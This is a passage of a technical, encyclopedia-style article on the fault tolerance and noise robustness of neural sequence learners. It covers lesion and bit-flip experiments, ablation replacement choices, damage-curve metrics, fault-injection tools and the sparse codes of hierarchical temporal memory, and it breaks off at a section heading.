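# Fault tolerance and noise robustness of neural sequence learners

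## Sequence learners, unit loss and corrupted inputs

A neural sequence learner is an artificial neural network that learns to predict later elements of a sequence from earlier ones. The elements can be words, characters, electricity readings or arbitrary symbols. The network consists of units (artificial neurons that each compute one value from their inputs) and the weighted connections between them. Even a network that learned well can predict badly in use if a unit or connection fails, the stored value of a weight changes, or the input is corrupted, for example by a frozen sensor or a mistyped word. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep predicting well despite damage inside the network, and noise robustness is the ability to do so despite corrupted input.

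Interest in fault tolerance and noise robustness is largely practical. Chips that run at low voltage save energy but make arithmetic errors, and McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained language models to cope with these errors. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, built a test for forecasters with faulty sensors because the usual tests measure error only under normal conditions. Biology also motivates some designers of sequence learners, who have tried to copy whatever lets brains keep working when they lose neurons and synapses.

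### Predicting the next element

At each time step, a sequence learner receives one element and predicts the next. The prediction is a probability for every possible symbol, or a number if the sequence consists of measurements. Some predictions need only the latest element, while others need one from several steps back. *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) gives a minimal example of the second kind.

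Suppose a network has learned two sequences, A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. C follows B in both, so B alone is enough to predict C. The element after C is D in the first sequence and Y in the second, and only the opening element, A or X, distinguishes the two cases. A network that uses just the current element has to guess between D and Y, and if the two sequences are equally common, it will be right half the time.

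The usual measure of this dependence is order, the minimum number of previous steps a learner must use to predict accurately. Predicting C is a first-order problem, and predicting D or Y is a third-order one. Natural sequences mix low and high orders. In program code, for example, the next symbol may depend on the last character or on a variable defined hundreds of lines earlier. In the shared middle of the two example sequences, B and C, the input carries no information about A, so the network must keep a trace of A, which a fault can destroy.

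### Where each family keeps the past

A feedforward network passes values from input to output and keeps no state between predictions. To apply it to a sequence, its designer gives it a window of the last few elements as a single input. The network cannot use anything before that window. If B and C can be followed by either D or Y, depending on an earlier element, a network with a window of two cannot determine which comes next.

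Recurrent networks read one element at a time and combine it with their hidden state, the values carried over from the previous step. The hidden state can in principle preserve a trace of an early element indefinitely. But the error signals used in training tend to vanish or explode as they pass back through many time steps, so simple recurrent networks learn long dependencies badly.

Long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, addresses this with a protected memory and a set of gates. Each gate is a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 that controls how much old content to keep, how much new input to write or how much of the memory to pass on. Transformers have since displaced LSTM in most language work, but the forecasting model TiRex is built on xLSTM, a descendant of LSTM. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) describes TiRex as among the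 best general-purpose time-series forecasters.

An echo state network is a recurrent network whose internal connections keep their random starting values. Training changes only the output weights, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the activity in this random "reservoir".

State space models, of which the Mamba series is the best known, also carry a hidden state but update it by a linear rule. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the rule for the earlier Mamba-2 as

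h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t

where h_t is the hidden state at step t, x_t the input, and γ_t and B_t determine how the input enters the state. The number α_t lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state survives. Mamba-2 computes it afresh from each input, so the length of its memory can change from one element to the next.

Transformers do not use a step-by-step hidden state. For every position they compute a query, a key and a value vector. An operation called attention compares the current query with the keys of the current and all earlier positions, then takes a weighted average of the corresponding values. During text generation the model stores past keys and values in a key-value cache, so A stays available as a separate entry however many elements follow. Transformers are the industry standard, though many recent large models mix attention layers with state space or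 similar layers.

Hierarchical temporal memory, a model of the cortex built on sparse codes, belongs to none of these families.

### Damage inside the network

The simplest internal fault is the loss of a unit, whose output then stays at zero whatever its inputs. Researchers call a deliberate loss a lesion or an ablation. A single connection can also be lost, which experimenters simulate by setting its weight to zero. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) compares this "stuck-at-0" fault to an open circuit in hardware and to the loss of synapses in the brain. Losing a unit has the same effect as losing all its outgoing connections at once.

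Weights can also remain in the network but have the wrong value. Noise may add a random amount to each weight or multiply it by a factor. *SpikeFI* (2024), a tool for injecting faults into spiking neural networks, defines a "perturbed synapse" in the second way. A weight may also get stuck at an extreme value.

A bit flip reverses a single binary digit in a stored number, and the size of the resulting change depends on which digit flips. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, reversing the last digit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, while reversing the top digit of the exponent changes it to 32,768. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in the intermediate values of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft language model, while it answered yes-or-no questions. Without faults, it was right 84 percent of the time. Flips in the top exponent digit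 reduced that to 63 percent, while flips in any other digit left it above 80 percent. Averaging over random bit positions therefore obscures the rare flips that do serious damage, because most flips do little or no harm.

Each of these faults can be permanent or transient. A permanent fault, such as a break in a memory cell holding a weight, affects every later computation, while a transient fault affects only one. Experiments differ in which kind they simulate. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes tests on image classifiers that kept the same flipped weights for a whole run of 1,000 pictures but drew new flips in the layers' outputs for every picture. McCourt and colleagues zeroed random blocks of four weights and chose new blocks at each forward pass (one run from input to output). They consider this harder for a network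 to learn to tolerate than a fixed lesion, because the network cannot adapt to one known set of missing parts.

How long a fault lasts has a measurable effect on accuracy. Huang and colleagues injected single bit flips into three language models while the models were processing problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Average accuracy was 42.4 percent without faults, 40.2 percent after a flip in an intermediate value, and 38.2 percent after a flip in a weight, which stayed wrong while the model generated its whole answer.

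### Damage to the input

Additive noise changes each measurement by a random amount, while a missing value is a reading that never arrives. The network still needs a number in that position, so the designer fills the gap with zero, an average or the last known reading. Unless the network also receives a marker for the gap, the substitute acts as an incorrect reading.

Temporal noise replaces elements of a sequence with wrong ones, which disrupts the context for later predictions. Its effect depends on which element is replaced. For example, a network may have learned both A-B-C-D and another sequence that ends in B-C-Y. If a random symbol replaces B in A-B-C-D, the A is still there and a good enough learner could still predict D. If the random symbol replaces A, nothing in the sequence indicates whether D or Y comes next, and no network can do better than guess. Internal faults, by contrast,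 leave the information in the input intact and damage only the network's ability to use it.

Sensor faults are rarely just random noise. If the true temperatures are 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees, a stuck sensor might report 20, 21, 21, 21. A sensor with a spike might report 20, 21, 80, 23, and one that drifts might report 20, 21.5, 23, 24.5. The spike is easy to spot. The stuck and drifting series look plausible, and averaging several readings does not cancel their errors because the errors all go in the same direction. Windmann and colleagues sort such structured faults into value faults, which change the recorded size of a signal, timing faults, which stretch or compress part of the history, and availability faults, which freeze or remove readings. Their benchmark corrupts only the input history, and forecasts are scored against the true future values, so any extra error comes from the fault.

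Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari (2026), in *Tureis*, a method for finding broken sensors in smart homes, define drift as a deviation that grows over time, whereas Windmann and colleagues use the term for a constant offset across the whole input window. A forecaster that handles one of these faults may well fail on the other.

### Why an error outlives its step

A classifier that misreads one photograph starts fresh with the next. A sequence learner usually does not, and a recurrent network with a single unit is enough to show why. Let its hidden state follow

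h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t

which is the Mamba-2 rule with α fixed at 0.5 and the input entering at full strength. The state starts at zero and the true input is 1 at every step. The table gives the hidden state without damage and under three faults: a missing input at step 2, which the network receives as zero; loss of the recurrent connection (the one with weight 0.5) at step 2 only; and permanent loss of that connection from step 2.

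| Step | No damage | Input missing at step 2 | Connection lost at step 2 only | Connection lost from step 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.625 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 1.8125 | 1.875 | 1 |

The missing reading causes an error of 1 in the state at step 2. The input is correct again from step 3, but the error only halves at each step, to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125. The error from the transient loss of the connection also halves at each step, but it starts smaller. Under the permanent loss, the error grows from 0.5 toward 1 because the damage recurs at every step.

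The recurrent weight determines how long an error lasts. If the weight were 0.9 instead of 0.5, an error of 1 would still be 0.73 three steps later, and at 1.1 it would have grown to 1.33. A low weight makes errors fade faster, but it also erases what the network is supposed to remember. With a weight of 0.5, only a quarter of A's contribution at step 1 remains when C arrives at step 3. In a linear unit with a fixed weight, errors and memories fade at the same rate. Gates let an LSTM or a Mamba model retain some inputs longer than others, although a corrupted input can also set a gate wrongly.

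How long a wrong input affects predictions depends on the architecture. In a feedforward network with a window of ten elements, a wrong input disturbs ten predictions and then has no further effect. In a transformer, a wrong element stays in the cache as long as the surrounding text does.

Errors can also re-enter a language model through its output. The model writes by choosing a token (a word or part of one), appending it to its own input and predicting again. If a transient fault disturbs the internal values but the model still picks the same token, as happens with many small errors, the text mostly continues as before, apart from the effects of any errors left in the cache. If the token changes, it becomes part of the input for every later prediction. Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini recovered less often from flips in the early steps of an answer than from flips in later steps.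 On one mathematics problem, flips at nearly all the steps they tested had little effect, but flips at two steps lowered accuracy by up to 10 percent. They suspect that such sensitive steps produce tokens that the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in the calculation.

Feedback sometimes lets a model correct an error. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that call software tools and read the results. They flipped two bits in one weight and left the fault in place for the whole task. In one of their test suites, an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B still completed the task in 24 percent of the runs in which the fault had produced a malformed tool call. The agent could notice that nothing had happened, or check its call against the tool's specification, and try again. It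 never recovered when the model repeated a single token up to its output limit, because such output contains no action and the test ends there.

### Tolerance without robustness

Research on hardware faults generally assumes that the input is genuine, and *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a review of this research, states that assumption explicitly. It also notes that some authors use "robustness" when discussing hardware faults, so readers can't tell from the word alone what a study tested.

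Fault tolerance and noise robustness do not always occur together. Cui and colleagues removed up to 30 percent of the cells from a hierarchical temporal memory network without reducing its accuracy. When they added temporal noise to the sequences, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of a learner that uses only the latest element. Their LSTM network lost accuracy quickly when they removed even a small share of its units. On noisy sequences, it did slightly better than hierarchical temporal memory if the noise had been present throughout training, but worse if the noise appeared only after training on clean sequences. The experiment therefore provides fairly clear evidence of fault tolerance without noise robustness, but little evidence of the reverse.

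A network can tolerate the loss of units but not corrupted inputs, because spare units can take over the work of lost ones but receive the same input as all the others. Ten copies of a forecaster connected to one frozen thermometer will produce the same wrong forecast. The one-unit network above illustrates the opposite case. With a recurrent weight of 0.9, its state sums over roughly the last ten inputs, so independent noise partly cancels out, but the network can't make any prediction if its only unit is removed.

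## Tests that measure degradation

Fault tolerance and noise robustness do not always occur together, so experimenters test them separately. Both tests have the same form. The experimenter damages the network or corrupts its input by a known amount, measures how well the network still predicts, and repeats this with larger amounts. The damage curve plots performance against that amount. A gentle slope means graceful degradation, a gradual loss of performance. Other curves stay almost level up to some amount of damage and then drop steeply.

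### A lesion test step by step

The experimenter trains a network and scores it undamaged on uncorrupted input to get a clean baseline. In the simplest design, the weights then stay frozen so that the damage is the only change. The experimenter chooses which components to remove, either at random or by importance, and removes them with a mask.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, applied random masks to five language models of about a billion parameters each. They damaged one weight matrix W in one layer at a time, replacing it with

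W̃ = W ⊙ M, where each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 with probability 1 − s

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a weight keeps its value where the mask holds a 1 and becomes zero where it holds a 0. The severity s is the expected share of weights lost. Roll and colleagues used severities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. Masking outputs instead of weights removes whole units. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) zeroed the output of every unit in a chosen set.

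The experimenter then scores the damaged network on the same test material as before. Roll and colleagues and Huang and colleagues made their language models always pick the most probable token, because random sampling can change an answer even without a fault. The experimenter then restores the network, randomly picks new parts to damage and repeats the test. The average score over these repeats is one point on the damage curve, and the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on chance. A corruption test follows the same steps but applies the noise or mask to the input and leaves the network intact.

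Zeroing only a handful of random sets of units may be too few trials to measure degradation reliably. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) zeroed 200 random sets of units in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code-writing model. Each set held 5 percent of the units in the model's feedforward blocks. A few sets did far more harm than the rest, presumably because they included units the model depends on.

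An experiment with too few random lesions can miss the units a network depends on. Suppose 3 of a network's 1,000 units are indispensable and each lesion removes 10 units at random. A single lesion misses all three 97 percent of the time. An experiment with 10 lesions has a 74 percent chance of missing them every time, in which case its damage curve would make the network look safe. With 200 lesions, that chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

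Roll and colleagues drew only one random mask for most conditions. In one model, at 75 percent severity, they compared five masks per condition. Simple features of the text, such as length and repetitiveness, varied almost as much between masks on the same matrix as between attention and feedforward matrices. A single mask is therefore weak evidence of which kind of matrix affects those features more.

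### What replaces a lost value

A lesion has to replace the lost value with something. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero, the obvious choice, to be neutral for a network. If a unit's output always lies between 2.9 and 3.1, later layers have adapted to a value near 3. Zero therefore gives them an input they have never received, even though the unit carried very little information. Replacing the output with its mean, 3, removes the information but keeps the output at its usual level. A third method, resampling, inserts the unit's value from a different, randomly chosen input.

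*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a component's output does harm. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of wrong information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. This constant carries no information about the current input, so any extra damage from using zero, the mean or a resampled value instead must come from spoofing.

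"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on completing sentences with the right name while one component's output was replaced with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, this damage was 11 percent of the damage from replacing the output with zero, 33 percent of the damage from using its mean, and 18 percent of the damage from resampling it from another input. Most of the damage measured by these three usual methods therefore came from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later components misleading input, rather than from losing the component's information.

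The choice between zero and mean replacement matters less in some networks than in others. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher for five model families, whose average outputs are close to zero. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-2, whose average outputs are often far from zero. For weights, the two methods can be nearly identical. When Roll and colleagues replaced lost weights with the mean of their matrix, the inserted values were about 0.2 percent of the size of the weights they replaced.

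The amount removed matters too. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) identified the components behind individual predictions of a small transformer. Replacing them with zero changed the prediction in 81 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for the mean and 75 percent for resampling. When Oskin instead kept these components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases with zero, but in only 5 percent with the mean and 3 percent with resampling. Many of the other components work against the predicted token, and zeroing them removes that opposition, so the 33 percent figure overstates how well the remaining components produce the prediction on their own.

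Replacing a unit's output with zero is still the right way to simulate a silent failure, because a real failure would disrupt later layers in the same way. Replacing it with the mean suits tests of what information the unit contributed. Mean replacement also approximates a repair, because a system that detected the dead unit could insert the mean itself.

Researchers must also choose whether to rescale the weights that remain. Removing half of a unit's incoming weights changes the size of its total input as well as its content. Dropout, a training method that silences random units, compensates by multiplying what remains by 1/(1 − s), where s is the fraction removed, so the multiplier is 2 when half is gone. Roll and colleagues deliberately omitted this step because it would strengthen the surviving weights, which a lesion does not do. Their curves therefore combine the effects of lost information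 and a weaker signal.

### Scores and the rankings they produce

When a model predicts symbols, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. When it predicts measurements, the simplest score is forecast error, often the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the true value. The usual score for language models is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 10 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

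Perplexity can grow by many orders of magnitude, so Qin and colleagues use the logarithm of a ratio:

Δ = log₁₀(perplexity after damage / perplexity before damage)

A Δ of 0 means no change. A Δ of 1, which Qin and colleagues used as their threshold for severe damage, means that perplexity rises tenfold, or equivalently that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens falls to a tenth of its former value. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model with an intact perplexity of 17.9, they found four units that could not all be removed safely. Removing any three raised perplexity to at most 24.9, a Δ of 0.14, while removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million, a Δ of 4.95. Plotting perplexity on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one would make the smaller rise invisible. A test that removed units four at a time would also miss the nearly flat part of the curve.

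Absolute loss is the damaged score's distance from the clean baseline, and relative loss divides that distance by the baseline. The two can rank the same models in opposite orders:

| | Clean error | Error after damage | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 400% |
| Model B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 150% |

Model A is more robust than Model B by absolute loss but less robust by relative loss. Model A forecasts better before and after the damage, so it is the better choice for forecasting despite its fivefold rise in error. Relative loss penalizes a low clean error because the same added error is a larger fraction of a small baseline. Readers can check whether the two measures rank the models differently only if the experimenter publishes the baselines along with the losses.

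A single accuracy score also hides changes in the kind of failure, because all failed answers count equally as wrong. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of language models and sorted the failed answers by type. On competition mathematics, low error rates mostly produced fluent text with faulty reasoning. At higher rates the models began to mix languages or stop early, and at still higher rates they produced malformed tokens. On programming problems, faulty logic was the main failure up to one flip per billion bits. Above that rate every failed answer consisted of malformed tokens, with no intermediate stage. Undamaged models also make reasoning mistakes, so failures at the lowest rates need to be compared with the clean baseline before they are attributed to bit flips.

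### Choices that decide the result

Random lesions imitate faults that hit units regardless of their importance, while targeted lesions estimate the worst case. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) most important for a set of school mathematics problems lowered the score by about 41 percent when their outputs were replaced with zeros and 36 percent when they were replaced with mean values. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 percent. A claim that the network "tolerates the loss of five heads" would therefore be roughly true only for the random lesion.

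A targeted lesion needs a random lesion of the same size as a control, because the damage might otherwise come from how much was removed rather than what was removed. When Roll and colleagues made this comparison in one of their models, removing a chosen matrix shortened the model's answers and narrowed their vocabulary, but removing the same number of weights at random did not.

Researchers comparing networks of different sizes must choose whether to damage the same fraction of each network or the same number of parts. Wen and colleagues mostly set an error rate per bit. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a rate of one in a billion flips about 112 of them. The same rate flips about 16 bits in a model with 1 billion such weights. At the lowest rate they tested, one in a trillion, the larger model would average about one flip per ten trials, so most trials would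 test an undamaged network. The networks that Cui and colleagues lesioned also differed greatly in size, which created a related problem.

Even a fraction is ambiguous until the experimenter specifies what it is a fraction of. In the study by Roll and colleagues, a severity of 100 percent means destroying one matrix in one layer, a small part of the model. Such lesions caused clear language failures in the models with a billion parameters, but in a model with 7 billion, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms on the study's aphasia test battery.

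With the weights frozen after the damage, the score shows how well the surviving parts work as they are. If learning continues, the score combines this tolerance with recovery, so a network that failed and then relearned its task could finish with the same score as one whose performance never dropped. Scoring the network immediately after the lesion and again at intervals separates tolerance from recovery.

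Corruption tests involve a similar choice about whether the network encounters the noise during training. A network trained with one kind of noise may have learned to discount it, so testing it on that noise measures how well it handles familiar corruption, while adding noise only at test time measures how well it handles unfamiliar corruption. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, this choice reversed the ranking of the LSTM and hierarchical temporal memory networks, so neither result alone would have justified calling one of them more robust to noise.

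### Floor effects and forecasters without skill

A floor effect occurs when a score has little or no room to fall. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25 percent. A model that starts at 30 percent can lose only about 5 points before it does no better than guessing, while one that starts at 90 percent can lose 65. The weaker model's damage curve will be flatter, but only because its score has less room to fall. For this reason, multiple-choice scores can even hide a collapse.

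Benchmarks also can't show differences among models so badly damaged that they all get the lowest possible score. After Qin and colleagues removed a few selected units from Llama-3.3-70B and from a DeepSeek model of the same size, both scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Yet perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 3.9 million for the Llama model and 22,000 for the DeepSeek model.

A comparison of two financial forecasting models shows how a lack of forecasting skill complicates a robustness test. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, trained a Mamba model and a transformer on about 21 years of daily data for large American companies. Each model used 60 trading days of data to forecast a stock's return over the next five. The researchers added random noise to the rescaled inputs at test time.

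Without noise, Mamba's mean squared error was 0.00184 and the transformer's was 0.00183. Mamba's error rose to 0.00227 at a noise standard deviation of 0.05, 0.00366 at 0.1, 0.01169 at 0.25 and 0.03253 at 0.5, nearly 18 times its error without noise. Over the same range, the transformer's error rose only to 0.00187.

Roy and colleagues nevertheless declined to call the transformer more robust, because neither model could forecast returns. They report an R² of about −0.008, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The models therefore had no forecasting skill for noise to degrade. A program that ignored its input and always printed the average would have matched the transformer's clean error and produced a flat damage curve.

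The transformer did not ignore its input completely. When the researchers shifted the inputs in the direction that raises the error fastest, its error grew from 0.00183 to 0.00341 at the largest shift, 0.1, while Mamba's grew from 0.00184 to 0.03138. The curves therefore show that Mamba's forecasts were much more sensitive to changes in the input. In a skilled forecaster, such sensitivity might come with using the input well, or it might simply be a weakness, and these data are not enough to tell which. For this reason, Roy and colleagues interpret only the shapes of the curves, and they withdrew an earlier suggestion that Mamba's internal representation made it more robust.

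They also discarded the relative version of another damage curve, from a test that removed features of the models' internal activity, because dividing by the small baseline error distorted it.

### What fault-injection software can damage

Fault-injection software automates the cycle of damaging, scoring and restoring a network. *GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name that does this for transformers. The tool can flip bits in weights or add random changes to them. It can add noise to the values that pass between layers, set some of them to zero at random, or clamp them to a limited range. It can also disable attention heads and corrupt the attention mask, which determines which positions a transformer may read. A severity setting controls the probability or size of each fault. The software records accuracy, perplexity and running time, and users can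 add their own faults and metrics.

Howard demonstrated the tool with two small experiments. The first added random noise to the weights of DistilBERT, a compact language model, as it classified film reviews as positive or negative. Howard targeted one layer at a time, at corruption probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1, with 30 random draws per layer. Accuracy fell significantly for all ten layers tested, but DistilBERT has only six transformer layers, so it is unclear what the ten "layers" were. The test set had only 50 reviews, so each review accounted for two percentage points of accuracy. Repeating the draws averages out random variation in where the noise lands, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of reviews.

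In the second experiment, Howard flipped single bits in ten layers of GPT-2, again with 30 draws per layer, and measured perplexity on 100 short passages. Perplexity increased significantly for only one layer. Howard flipped only bits in the mantissa, the digits that set a number's precise value within its order of magnitude. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 tolerates mild faults, but it does not test exponent flips, which are the most likely to do serious harm. Howard describes both experiments as preliminary and notes that random noise is an imperfect stand-in for real hardware faults.

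Other tools offer finer control over when and where a fault occurs. Huang and colleagues' injector, LLMFI, lets the user choose the bit, the part of the model and the stage of text generation, such as reading the prompt or producing the first token. It adds roughly 10 to 15 percent to the running time. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes a framework that flips bits in a graphics processor's registers as the processor executes instructions. It can therefore inject faults in the middle of a calculation, whereas a tool that edits only weights or layer outputs can only imitate the effects of those faults.

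## Sparse codes and thresholds in hierarchical temporal memory

Hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) is a sequence learner modeled on the neocortex and developed by the company Numenta. Numenta researchers Hawkins and Ahmad (2016) give the standard account of how it learns sequences in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*. They attribute its fault tolerance to sparse distributed representations, codes in which only a small share of many units is active and each active unit represents part of the item. They support this with a probability argument and a lesion experiment. Cui and colleagues, also at Numenta, added a second lesion experiment comparing HTM with other networks.

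### Columns, cells and segments

The network in both experiments has 65,536 units, which the HTM literature calls cells, arranged in 2,048 columns of 32. All the cells in a column respond to the same input, and each element of a sequence activates the roughly 40 columns (2 percent) that match it best. The set of active columns therefore identifies the current element, whatever came before it.

Which cells fire within those columns depends on the context. In the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, C activates the same 40 columns both times. Once the network has learned the sequences, only one cell per column fires, usually a different one after A than after X. The two resulting sets of 40 cells are called C′ and C″. Each column has 32 cells, so each element has 32⁴⁰ possible sets, and the network won't run out of codes for different contexts.

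Each cell has up to 128 dendritic segments, modeled on the branches through which a biological neuron receives most of its signals. A segment is a group of synapses, or connections from other cells in the network. If more than 15 of a segment's connected synapses come from active cells, the segment puts its own cell into a predictive state. The cell does not fire yet, but it gains an advantage over its neighbors if its column becomes active at the next step.

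Cui and colleagues write the predictive state of cell i in column j at step t as

π_ij(t) = 1 if ‖D̃_ij^d ⊙ A(t)‖₁ > θ for at least one segment d, and 0 otherwise

A(t) is a table of 0s and 1s that marks the active cells. D̃ is a table of the same size that marks the cells from which segment d has a connected synapse. Multiplying the two entry by entry leaves a 1 for each active synapse, and the double bars denote the number of 1s. The threshold θ is 15.

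Whether the cell fires depends on the current input and on the predictions made one step earlier:

a_ij(t) = 1 if column j is active and π_ij(t−1) = 1
a_ij(t) = 1 if column j is active and no cell in it was in the predictive state at t−1
a_ij(t) = 0 otherwise

Under the first line, a predicted cell fires and keeps the other cells in its column inactive. Under the second, if no cell in an active column was in the predictive state, all 32 fire together, which HTM users call bursting. An element that arrives without context makes all 40 of its columns burst, so 1,280 cells fire. For example, if the network receives just B and C, both C′ and C″ become active and the network predicts both D and Y.

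Learning changes only the synapses on the segments. Each synapse has a permanence between 0 and 1 and counts as connected only above 0.5. When a segment has correctly predicted its cell, the permanences D on that segment change by

ΔD = p⁺ Ḋ ⊙ A(t−1) − p⁻ Ḋ ⊙ (1 − A(t−1))

where Ḋ marks every synapse on the segment, connected or not. Synapses from cells that were active a step earlier gain p⁺, and the rest lose p⁻. Cui and colleagues set both to 0.1. In a column that burst, the network reinforces the segment that came closest to the threshold. If none matches, it starts a new segment with up to 32 synapses to cells that were active a step earlier. New synapses begin at 0.21, so they need three reinforcements before they count, and a transition that occurs only once leaves no working connection behind. Segments that predict wrongly lose 0.01 per synapse. The rule uses only information available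 at the synapse and its cell, with no error signal sent back from the output.

Cui and colleagues compared the set of predicted cells with the code of every symbol seen so far and predicted the symbol with the largest overlap.

### The chance of a false match

A threshold well below the number of synapses lets a segment respond to a damaged version of its pattern, but it also makes the segment easier to trigger by accident. Hawkins and Ahmad calculate the probability of such an accident. Let n be the number of cells, a the number active at one time, s the number of synapses on the segment, and m the smallest number of active synapses that triggers it. For a random pattern,

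P(false match) = Σ_{b=m}^{s} C(s, b) · C(n − s, a − b) / C(n, a)

C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a cells out of n. The denominator counts all patterns of a active cells, and the numerator counts those that include at least m of the cells the segment connects to.

In the network described above, n is 65,536, a is 40 when the input is fully predicted, and m is 16. For a segment with 32 synapses, the formula gives a chance of about 7 in 10⁴⁵ that a random pattern triggers it. When all 40 columns burst and 1,280 cells are active, the chance rises to about 2 in 10¹⁹. Even if every cell had all 128 of its segments, the network would have only about 8.4 million segments, so accidental predictions would be extremely rare. Such a forgiving threshold is safe because activity is sparse. In a dense code with half of all cells active, a random pattern would trigger the same segment 57 percent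 of the time.

The code also needs enough active cells to be reliable. In *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) compare two 1,024-bit codes in which two patterns match if they share at least half their active bits. With 4 active bits and a threshold of 2, random patterns match once in 14,587 comparisons. With 20 active bits and a threshold of 10, they match less than once in 10¹³.

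Predicting several inputs at once makes false matches more likely, because the network has to check each input against the combined codes of all the candidates. In another example from the 2015 paper, 20 patterns of 20 active bits share one 1,024-bit code. A random pattern falls entirely inside this union about once in 5 billion tries. If the network accepts 18 matching bits out of 20, to allow for noise, the false match rate rises to once in 4 million. Doubling the code to 2,048 bits lowers the rate at that same threshold to once in 223 billion.

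All these figures assume random, unrelated patterns. Codes for similar inputs, such as neighboring temperatures, are designed to overlap, so false matches between them are much more common. Hawkins and Ahmad incorrectly report a false-match chance of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a segment with 20 synapses and a threshold of 10 when 2,000 of 200,000 cells are active. Their formula gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is a thousand times higher but still negligible.

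### Why lost cells rarely stop a prediction

The gap between the number of synapses and the threshold also protects a segment from the loss of cells. Suppose a segment has 32 synapses and all of them are active when its pattern appears in the undamaged network. It can lose 16 of them and still put its cell into the predictive state. If each cell in the network dies independently with probability q, the chance that the segment falls silent is the chance that no more than 15 of its 32 source cells survive:

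P(silent) = Σ_{k=0}^{15} C(32, k) (1 − q)^k q^{32−k}

This comes to about 0.5 percent after a 30 percent loss of cells, 9 percent after 40 percent and 43 percent after 50 percent. The result depends heavily on how many synapses the segment has, as the same calculation for other sizes shows:

| Active synapses before damage | 30% of cells lost | 40% of cells lost | 50% of cells lost |
|---|---|---|---|
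| 20 | 76% | 95% | 99% |
| 32 | 0.5% | 9% | 43% |
| 40 | 0.002% | 0.3% | 8% |

The assumption that all 32 synapses are normally active is optimistic. If only 28 were active, a 30 percent loss would silence about 5 percent of segments instead of 0.5 percent.

Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, derive the corresponding formula for a fixed number of silenced cells. In their example, a pattern consists of 300 active cells, and a segment with a threshold of 12 has synapses to 30 of them. With 60 of the 300 cells silenced, the segment misses the pattern less than once in 10 million cases.

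A silent segment does not necessarily cause a wrong prediction, because each element is represented by 40 cells, each with its own segment. After a 30 percent loss, about 28 of the 40 cells for D survive, and nearly all of them still enter the predictive state. Hardly any other symbol would overlap with the predictive cells as much. However, the 40 segments do not fail independently, because they all draw on the same C′ cells. If only 17 of those 40 C′ cells happen to survive, most of the segments for D fall below the threshold. Heavy damage should therefore wipe out some transitions almost completely and leave others nearly intact.

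The activation rule also stops small losses from building up along a sequence. If a C′ cell survives but its segment no longer becomes active, no cell in its column is in the predictive state, so the whole column bursts and the C′ cell fires anyway. The burst also activates some cells that belong to other contexts. After a 30 percent loss, about 12 of C's 40 columns have lost their C′ cell. These columns burst too, activating about 8 C″ cells. A segment that predicts Y then has about 7 active synapses on average, fewer than the 16 it needs, so the network still predicts only D.

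### The two damage tests of 2016

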